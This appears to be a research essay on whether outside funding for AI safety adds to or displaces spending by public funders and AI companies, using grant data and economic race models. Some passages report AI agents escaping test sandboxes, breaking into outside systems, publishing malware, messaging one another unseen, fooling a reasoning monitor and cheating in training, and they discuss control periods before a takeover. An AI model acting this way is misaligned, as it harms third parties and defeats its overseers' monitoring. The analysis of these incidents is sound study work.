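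## Has it drawn in universities and public research funders?

Early funders have also paid into public agencies' research programmes, the most direct way to bring in public money. Academics apply for the grants, so such a programme can change what universities study as well as how much a government spends.

### A partnership with the National Science Foundation

In February 2023, two months before Britain announced its AI taskforce, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited research proposals on the safety of machine-learning systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) budgets $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, each required to offer rigorous evidence that its system would behave safely. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The negotiations took a year, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum.

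The NSF contributed three dollars for each one from Open Philanthropy, which looks like an r of +3. The true value is almost certainly lower, because the NSF funds a great deal of computer science and some of its $15 million would probably have gone to similar projects anyway. If $10 million would have, r was +1. The NSF also funded related subjects with other public agencies, including a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI, funded with NIST and run across four universities. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the institute's latest projects on safer drones, public trust in AI and AI policy in local government. The long negotiation with the NSF is weak evidence that it would not have funded safety work anyway, since an agency that already planned a safety programme should have needed less persuading.

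The NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe. The NSF later announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million. Most were for research on robots, self-driving vehicles, power grids or the mathematics of controlling such machines. Only two dealt mainly with generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

If only those two count as work on catastrophic risk, and the full $20 million was split in the same proportion, the programme funded about $3.6 million of such work, less than Open Philanthropy put in. This count is harsh, because a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a robot might later help with much more capable systems. But a funder that shares a programme with a public agency may increase funding for a broad subject while reducing it for the part it cares about most.

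The programme's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived it, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The programme was planned to last only two years, so it was not cancelled. Still, the best evidence of lasting crowding in would have been a third year that the NSF funded alone.

American agencies have kept some interest in the subject. The grant-search company Granted reports that the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA plan a forum called AI Forge, with university grants of about $750,000 to $3 million and a role for CAISI, the federal testing centre. Early funders could claim some credit if their grants helped make the research respectable. But national security could explain the agencies' interest equally well, since they asked universities about their national security partnerships.

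### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, with many more partners. The UK government announced it in July 2025 with "over £15 million" in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, computing credits and introductions to private investors. The White House had called for similar research funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, so the idea already had support in more than one government.

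The total had reached £27 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million and announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

| Type of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK and Canadian AI safety institutes, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
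| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund is listed as a funder of the Alignment Project. Their influence was indirect, through whatever part early spending played in creating the institute and through people such as Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who sits on the project's advisory board. The project is therefore better evidence of how outside funders react to one another than of how they react to early funders.

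The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million more, although reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of them. The number of applications is weaker evidence of interest in alignment than it looks, because academics who are short of money apply for whatever is available.

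OpenAI said its money would pay for more projects without influencing which ones the institute chose, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If OpenAI's description is right, its contribution should be judged by the 12 or so lowest-ranked projects that won funding, which were probably a little weaker than the average grant.

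The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and in March the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect one. By mid-August applications were closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round results. The extra £12 million helped pay for a bigger first round but has not so far led to a regular programme.

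### Other public calls

The institute had made academic grants before. In May 2024 the UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited researchers in any field to study what happens when AI spreads through society. One stated aim was to build a research community. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the programme made 20 grants worth about £4 million. In 2025 the institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to a contract notice (UK AI Security Institute, 2025). Academics who missed out on the Alignment Project could therefore seek public money elsewhere, but usually in smaller sums.

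Canada pays for part of its academic AI safety work through the Alignment Project, a British fund. CIFAR, a research charity that runs the Canadian institute's research programme, committed C$1 million to it. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Adding the Alignment Project's £27 million to a country-by-country total of government spending will therefore probably count this money twice.

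ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, backs the Alignment Project and also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. Funding was still open in September 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, the practice of proving that software does what its designers specified. Few people would have called these subjects AI safety ten years ago, so ARIA has either drawn new researchers into the field or paid researchers to relabel work they were already doing.

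### How much of the money was new?

Leverage is easy to overstate when several funders contribute to the same fund. Suppose a government puts £15 million into a research fund and other funders add £12 million. The apparent leverage is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8. If half of the £12 million would have gone to alignment research anyway, only £6 million is new and the true leverage is 0.4. Alignment research would have gained £21 million, although the government would advertise a £27 million fund.

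These figures resemble the Alignment Project's, but the calculation can't simply be applied to it. The first £15 million came from ten organisations, including Anthropic and Amazon, and the government did not say how much was public. Some of the later £12 million may have come from the Australian government. If £9 million of the first sum and £2 million of the second were public, then British and other public funders put in £11 million, private funders put in £16 million, and apparent leverage is about 1.5. That is nearly twice the leverage calculated by dividing the later £12 million by the first £15 million, although the fund is the same.

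Money that the Alignment Project receives from a general research council is more likely to be new to AI safety than money from a specialist donor. UK Research and Innovation funds every academic subject, so without the project some of its contribution could have gone to something unrelated, such as battery chemistry. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to pay for AI safety, so its contribution would very probably have gone to the field anyway.

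OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is an intermediate case. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* explains the grant by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside frontier companies. If OpenAI had already decided to give the money to outside researchers, the British fund only affected which researchers received it. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on a product, all of it was new funding for safety. If the money came out of OpenAI's internal safety budget, universities gained but total spending on safety stayed the same.

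### Credits and computing power

Companies make much of their contribution in kind. At the Alignment Project's launch, Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The government did not make clear whether its £15 million included these credits. If so, only about £10 million was left for everything else.

Credits matter far more for a new biosecurity lab that the British government announced in October 2026. Stan (2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*) reports that the government will put in £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, all of it in credits, model access and technical support. Nobody has said how many years either sum covers. The lab will use AI to find new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines, so only part of its work would count as AI safety.

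An apparent leverage of 2 would be very misleading here. Suppose, again only for illustration, that all £200 million is credits at list price, that the lab uses half of them, and that each pound's worth costs the companies 40p to supply. The companies then give up £40 million, and the response rate is at most 0.4. The rate would be lower still if the companies would otherwise have given some of the same access to other biosecurity researchers. That is likely in OpenAI's case because it is using an existing programme, Rosalind Biodefense.

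The credits' value to the lab depends on how much it had planned to spend on AI models. If it had planned to spend £30 million, the gift frees that money for scientists and equipment. Any credits beyond that are worth less to the lab than cash, because it can't use them to pay virologists.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, made a similar offer the same month. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* puts it at $50 million of computing a year for five years. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant, that is about £37 million a year, more than the entire first round of the Alignment Project. Nvidia will supply the computing through its British cloud partners, so the pledge also benefits its business. It could still be very useful to university researchers, who rarely have enough computing power to experiment on large models.

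### New research or a new label?

Even new money for AI safety adds little if academics use it to continue their existing work. The Alignment Project's organisers wanted newcomers, and the UK AI Security Institute asked for help from people in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The three projects it highlighted in February are a fair sample of what such a call can attract, although funders tend to highlight their most interesting grants.

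One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems. It was already working on the problem, so the grant gave it more money without bringing in anyone from another subject. (Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board.)

Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to apply this research to AI systems, for example by asking what a system should remember about its users. This looks like a real change of subject, since they would be using their existing methods on a problem that is new to them.

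The Stanford project is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a method for training AI models that Silverstein had already helped develop. They hope it will make the results of training more predictable and so easier to steer towards safety. They will also test whether it makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want regardless of safety. The grant probably led them to ask some safety questions they would not otherwise have asked, but it is unclear how much of the remaining work would have happened anyway.

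Relabelling also affects how much universities contribute. Suppose a £450,000 grant leads a professor to spend a third of her time on alignment for three years, while her university continues to pay her £150,000 annual salary. The university has then contributed £150,000 of her time, which no list of grants would include, and r is about +0.33. If she only rewrites the description of her existing research, the university adds nothing, and most of the £450,000 does nothing for AI safety.

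The NSF tried to prevent the crudest relabelling by refusing proposals that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. This kept out researchers with no interest in safety, but an engineer who had spent ten years proving that robots would not hit people could qualify without changing their research. Nvidia's pledge may be easier to use for work other than safety. Part of it supports an Oxford lab that studies how AI systems can continue learning and a University College London lab that explores new designs for open-source AI. Both can do safety research, but neither is devoted only to it. Canada's grants also went partly to established AI researchers. Two of the four recipients already held publicly funded research chairs in AI, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they work.

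Any count of safety papers, authors or grants depends on how safety is defined. The NSF's definition included robustness, rare disasters and human error, and all 11 of its announced projects fit it. The Alignment Project asked how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems try to. Judging by the NSF's summaries, perhaps two of the 11 projects would fit that definition, so a count using the NSF's would find more than five times as much safety research in the same grants. Counting papers that use the phrase "AI safety" is no better, because authors have a reason to add the phrase once there is money for safety research.

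A more reliable method would be to compare what the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants go on to publish. If the winners publish much more on alignment than they used to and the others don't, the money changed what academics study. If both groups publish more, most of them were probably already moving into the field, unless the unsuccessful applicants found another funder.

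It is too early to know whether the newcomers will stay. The British fund made its awards only in February 2026, and the NSF's larger projects could last four years, so some from its 2023 competition may run into 2027. Newcomers are more likely to leave because there is no second British round. When the first grants end, an economist who has spent two years on alignment will need another funder to continue that work, while economics departments and research councils will still fund economics.

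## Does outside safety work replace what companies and governments would have done anyway?

A grant can pay newcomers to do good safety research and still add little, if an AI company would have done the same research a few months later. A September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum generalized this worry and added a second argument. Companies and governments do more about safety after AI systems visibly go wrong, so outside work that prevents small failures may reduce what they do later. If both arguments are right, much of the safety work that philanthropists fund has an r of −1 or lower.

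### Work that companies would pay for themselves

AI companies have commercial reasons to work on safety, since it protects their reputation and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. In the post's simplified model, a company adds to its safety budget until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

Suppose a dollar spent on capabilities always earns a company $2, while the next dollar spent on safety earns 100 ÷ S dollars once $S million of safety work exists. The company wants S to be 50, where the next safety dollar also earns $2. If a foundation pays a non-profit to do $10 million of the same work and publish the results, the company needs to fund only the other $40 million. It cuts its safety budget by $10 million, so r is −1. The foundation would have to spend more than $50 million to raise the total.

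This displacement is slightly worse than in the basic model of public goods, where a funder that received help spent part of what it saved on the problem. This company spends everything it saves on capabilities, which may bring the dangers closer, though the author thinks this extra harm is small because safety budgets are small. Published research can also displace several companies' spending at once. If three companies were in the same position, each would cut $10 million and r would be −3, although each would still have $50 million worth of safety work to use.

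The argument assumes that companies care only about the commercial return, that they can use the outside work in place of their own, and that they would soon have done that work themselves. It also assumes that outside work doesn't change how much safety is worth to them, and this assumption is often false. If the non-profit's results alarmed customers enough to raise the return from 100 ÷ S to 140 ÷ S, the company would want $70 million of safety work in total. It would spend $60 million of its own, $10 million more than before, and r would be +1.

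The author says this argument doesn't apply to work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research that may not pay off for years, ways to verify an international treaty, and policy advocacy. The author also accepts that some companies may spend a little on catastrophic risk for its own sake, and that staff who care about it may do better work than staff who only want good scores on safety metrics. The author thinks that until recently companies had so little commercial reason to do relevant work that funders lost little by ignoring the argument. The argument is therefore mostly a warning about future grants, and does little to show that early spending displaced anything.

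### How a safety method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how safety research can become commercially useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to solve a safety problem: how to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

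A foundation that paid for this research in 2018 would have displaced little commercial spending, because no chatbot business existed to pay for it. By 2024, a similar grant would have duplicated work that every large developer was already doing. So r for one line of research can fall from about zero to about −1 within a few years.

Judging the 2018 grant by what companies spend on human feedback today would give a large positive r, but that would be misleading too. Most of this spending improves products, and a method that made chatbots easier to sell also gave investors a reason to fund more capable models. The case also weakens the exemption for long-range research, because a funder can avoid work that companies do now but can't easily tell which of today's impractical ideas companies will want in five years.

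### What company teams work on

Much of the safety work inside companies is closely tied to their products. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that tests whether models stay honest and harmless and develops the ideal persona for the company's assistant, Claude. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Safety*, its list of safety announcements, included new protections for teenagers and a tool for stopping AI workloads. Companies would probably do most of this without encouragement from philanthropists.

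Some safety work may also soon become cheap for companies to do themselves. Anthropic has experimented with having Claude develop fixes for narrow alignment failures. If those fixes work on real products, a grant for the same kind of fix will add very little. But Anthropic acknowledges that the failures it studied were narrower than those in production, and that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have a way to measure.

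Commercial priorities may also affect where companies use the safeguards they already have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the tests behind the July break-in lacked many of the protections in customers' versions. In later experiments, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up made models over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around them. At Anthropic, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

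Testers remove some safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do, so commercial priorities don't fully explain the two gaps. But more research would not have closed either gap, because both companies already had the tools. An outside inspector might have noticed that the companies weren't using them.

These companies also act on motives other than profit. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed as having cost the company money, including strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to one of its models and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of the decisions. He also discusses evidence on the other side, such as Anthropic dropping its promise to stop development on its own if it couldn't show that the risks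 were under control. If a company does care about catastrophic risk, it might spend the money that outside research saves it on other safety work, in which case displacement would do less damage than the model implies.

### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

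According to about six anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than 20%. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the last year.

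Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. One said it had existed from the start. The team published experiments that December in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left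 by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

This history supports the claim that companies mostly pay for safety work that helps them now. It also supports outside funding for long-range research, because OpenAI kept that work short of resources. The 2023 announcement itself could have done harm if it had led a foundation to move its money to another problem, in expectation of computing power that OpenAI never provided.

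OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety staff. In early 2026 it broke up a seven-person team responsible for keeping the company to its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. After the Hugging Face break-in, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had changed only one leader, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

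Even if the *Financial Times* was right, the effect on safety is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team's warnings can go unread, and that moving its members puts them closer to the engineers. But David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October in protest at the company's safety culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A funder deciding whether a company is adequately handling a problem therefore has to guess how long the team working on it will last.

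### The case for independent funding

Soon after the largest developers announced a fund for safety research in October 2023, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which raises money for independent researchers, argued in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that this wasn't enough. According to ARM Fund, companies choose research that suits their strengths, such as experiments on their largest models and tests for dangerous capabilities, and neglect alignment theory, resistance to deliberate attacks, and efforts to understand small models in detail. ARM Fund also argued that companies hire established researchers but do little to train newcomers.

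The ARM Fund has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its list of neglected subjects is now about three years old. The fund also mentions that companies later adopted some methods developed outside them. That is a success for whoever funded those methods, but it means the list of neglected subjects keeps changing, as happened with human feedback.

The rest of its case doesn't depend on what companies neglect. Companies have reasons to play down risks or overstate how well they can control them, and outside researchers are freer to disagree. Suppose a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and a foundation pays a non-profit to repeat the test. The second test may find nothing new, and the company may even cut its own testing in response. Officials would still have a result from someone who doesn't profit from the model's release, which is worth something even if r is −1.

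Safety funding can be partly independent of AI developers. The developers' own fund, now worth over $10 million, has received support from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn as well as from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

### When preventing failures reduces later effort

The post's second argument compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures make people more aware of the risks, so companies spend more and governments pass rules. Failures then become rarer, awareness fades, and effort falls again. Outside work that prevents failures may therefore replace work that companies and governments would have done in response to them.

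If a $10 million grant prevents a small incident that would have led companies to spend $30 million more on safety, r is −3. But suppose only $10 million of that $30 million would have gone towards catastrophic risk, the work the funder cares about, and the rest towards protecting the companies from embarrassment. Then the grant left total spending on catastrophic risk unchanged. Neither calculation counts the harm the incident would have done.

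This argument needs more assumptions than the first. Failures have to be visible, people have to respond to them, and the response has to help with the risks that matter most. Outside funders also have to have too little money to raise safety effort above the level that failures would produce anyway.

People also need time to learn from failures. The author divides the future into three periods. In the first, AI systems couldn't take over the world even if nobody restrained them, so people can survive failures and learn from them. In the second, only monitoring and other controls prevent a takeover. In the third, controls no longer work, and safety depends entirely on whether the systems are aligned. On this view, preventing failures in the first period may do slight harm, while controls become essential in the second. The author suggests that companies should wait before using some controls,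 and that researchers might keep their work on them secret.

Following this advice would require knowing when the first period ends, which the author admits may be very uncertain. The author adds in a footnote that small failures can lead to work that prevents larger ones, so doing less safety work now would not necessarily produce the large warnings that might persuade governments to agree a treaty.

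The author again exempts ambitious alignment research, treaty verification and advocacy, since they prevent few near-term failures. Tests that expose problems can raise awareness, but they can also lead companies to fix them before they cause a public failure.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 are the best test of this argument so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to pass a hacking test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

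OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment, separated its test environments more strictly from the internet, and began training models to stop when a task is impossible instead of looking for a way to cheat. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4–15 million.

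OpenAI also began monitoring all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would add about 5% to the total. That would be less than the fifth that OpenAI once promised to Superalignment, and it would go more to watching models than to research. Altman said in an interview quoted by thezvi that OpenAI had also moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research, but he gave no figure.

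Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's largest transfer of staff was part of an effort that began in April, before anyone knew about the incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because its models were becoming more capable. That month it also froze changes to its training environments and found problems in more than 10% of them.

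| Change | Began or announced | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | April | More capable models, growing exposure to attack |
| Anthropic freezes training environments for about a month | April | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and other faults |
| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests | After the July disclosures | The incidents |
| OpenAI pauses some training and expands monitoring | August | The break-in, and its next model's hacking ability |
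| Anthropic delays its next model and moves over 100 more staff | Late 2026 | A higher safety standard |

Comparing the companies before and after July would therefore overstate the incidents' effect. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei likewise said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. Companies like to appear to be planning ahead, so these statements deserve some scepticism, but the April changes are hard to explain as a reaction to events in July.

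A failure at OpenAI clearly led Anthropic to look for failures of its own. Anthropic started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. It might otherwise not have found its own incidents until much later. This doesn't show how far one developer's actions change another's spending.

Companies are now more likely to do some of the research that outsiders might have funded. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. A foundation that wants to fund research on how cheating in training affects behaviour should check more carefully than it needed to a year ago what companies are already doing. Anthropic does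 not publish its total safety budget, so nobody can calculate how much its safety spending changes in response to incidents.

### Why failures are a poor substitute for safety work

Failures hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to deal with an intrusion across many of its servers. One Claude model published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. A funder who let such failures happen would be accepting this kind of harm in exchange for a response that might never come. No one can ensure that the next failure will be large enough to alarm governments but small enough to contain.

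Companies can also respond late. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed for about seven months. These delays weaken the thermostat argument, because if companies overlook small failures and react only to large ones, preventing the small ones does little to reduce the companies' later effort.

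Companies may also fix the failure they saw and miss a different one. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught most of the incidents but missed the most worrying one, because the model's claim to be in a simulation convinced the monitor too. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen did catch it. The post acknowledges this problem. Effort may settle at a level that seems adequate for visible failures, even while AI systems hide worse ones.

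Public concern doesn't depend only on failures, either. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in attention to AI risk in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and company heads called for a slowdown. The incidents had been public for weeks by then. They probably made people more willing to listen, but a researcher's warning seems to have done more to get the public's attention.

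A useful response also needs people ready to make it. According to Fortune (2026), the early-funded groups METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in and produced a 91-page analysis, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave METR and three other groups much deeper access to its models and staff, partly to meet its commitments under a White House agreement. Britain's October Budget could likewise expand an existing institute.

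For work of this kind, failures and early spending are complements. Money spent on training investigators or drafting rules before an incident makes the response faster and probably better directed, which is partly why the author recommends policy advocacy. There may still be too few investigators. METR is running two separate assessments inside OpenAI and has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

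## Does one developer's safety spending raise or lower its competitors'?

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows that developers watch each other. If they also adjust their safety spending in response to each other's, a grant that changes one company's safety budget could change its competitors' too.

Two firms' spending decisions are strategic complements if an increase by one leads the other to increase too, and strategic substitutes if it leads the other to cut back. Suppose two developers each spend a fixed amount on safety plus b times what the other spends, and a new chief executive adds $1 million to the first developer's fixed amount.

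If b is 0.5, firm 2 responds by adding $500,000, and firm 1 then adds another $250,000. If b is −0.5, firm 2 cuts $500,000, and firm 1 then adds $250,000 to make up half of the cut. In both cases, each further response is half the size of the one before.

| b | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +$1.33m | +$0.67m | +$2.00m |
| 0 | +$1.00m | no change | +$1.00m |
| −0.5 | +$1.33m | −$0.67m | +$0.67m |

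The total rises by 1 ÷ (1 − b) dollars for each dollar that firm 1 adds at the start. A campaign that persuades one company to spend more on safety therefore raises the total three times as much when b is 0.5 as when it is −0.5.

When firms' safety spending is complementary, cuts spread too. If free outside research leads firm 1 to cut its safety budget by $1 million, and b is 0.5, the two firms' combined spending falls by $2 million. A positive b therefore helps a funder only if its grant raises firm 1's spending.

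### Reasons to match a rival, and reasons not to

One developer's safety spending can raise its competitors' when customers compare companies. A bank that sees one developer publish its safety tests may ask others for the same. Regulators may require every company to do what the most careful one already does, and researchers may prefer to work for a more careful employer. Shared standards also make it cheaper to match a rival's safety work, since a company can adopt a test the rival has already designed.

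Free riding makes b negative. If the public blames the whole industry for any serious accident, a company benefits from its rivals' precautions without paying for them, so it has less reason to take its own. A rival that stops to run more tests also gives others a chance to overtake it.

The same delay relieves the pressure on competitors to rush, but it also increases what they could gain by rushing. Economists' models emphasise one effect or the other, and their assumptions largely determine whether b is positive or negative.

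### Races with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

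If nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. But if e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

In the two-team example, if one team cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.4, the other does best by cutting its own to about 0.47, so b is about 0.33. This result depends on safety lowering a team's score as much as capability raises it, and on only one team winning the prize. Safety work that improves a product, as human feedback did, would weaken the first assumption.

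Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made a similar argument, without a formal model, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI. They believed that many companies wanted to be more careful but feared losing ground to less careful rivals. Such companies would match one another's caution, so b would be positive. They argued that cooperation is easier if companies trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all suffer if everyone cheated.

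Their argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they admitted might not exist. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the first company. A company that gains less by being first has less need to respond when a rival rushes.

Early funders have sometimes backed a developer directly, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn did with Anthropic. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the related policy of making computing power cheaper for one developer. In its model, each developer divides its computing power between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

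The results depend on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. In one example, a developer quadruples its computing power and keeps the same split between safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% if better performance makes safety only slightly harder, but fall by 29% if it makes safety much harder.

A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company is free to be careful, but a small subsidy can make one more likely. Jensen and colleagues also found that, in the particular cases they solved numerically, helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety overall. A donor therefore can't assume that backing the more careful of two similar companies makes the race safer.

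### Disasters that hurt every developer

Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change how fast they develop their models at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

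When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader stops when it gets too far ahead of safety research and waits for the research to catch up. When the risk is moderate, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public promise to slow down could matter in that case just by changing expectations.

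Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities could. If the firms slow capabilities to match safety research, they lose 5 percentage points of growth. They are jointly better off doing so only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 5% a year. If safety research advanced at 80% of the maximum speed of capabilities, that threshold would fall to about 2%. Early funders who speed up safety research could therefore make restraint easier to sustain, even if no company changes its safety budget.

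The two models differ on transparency. In Armstrong's example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if everyone's capability is public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is the problem, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Developers release new AI systems several times a year and can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point. But it has only two firms, and nobody knows how to measure progress in safety research.

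*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives less reason to expect that one lab's restraint will spread. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing to devote to making models more capable, while each devotes a fixed 5% to safety. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

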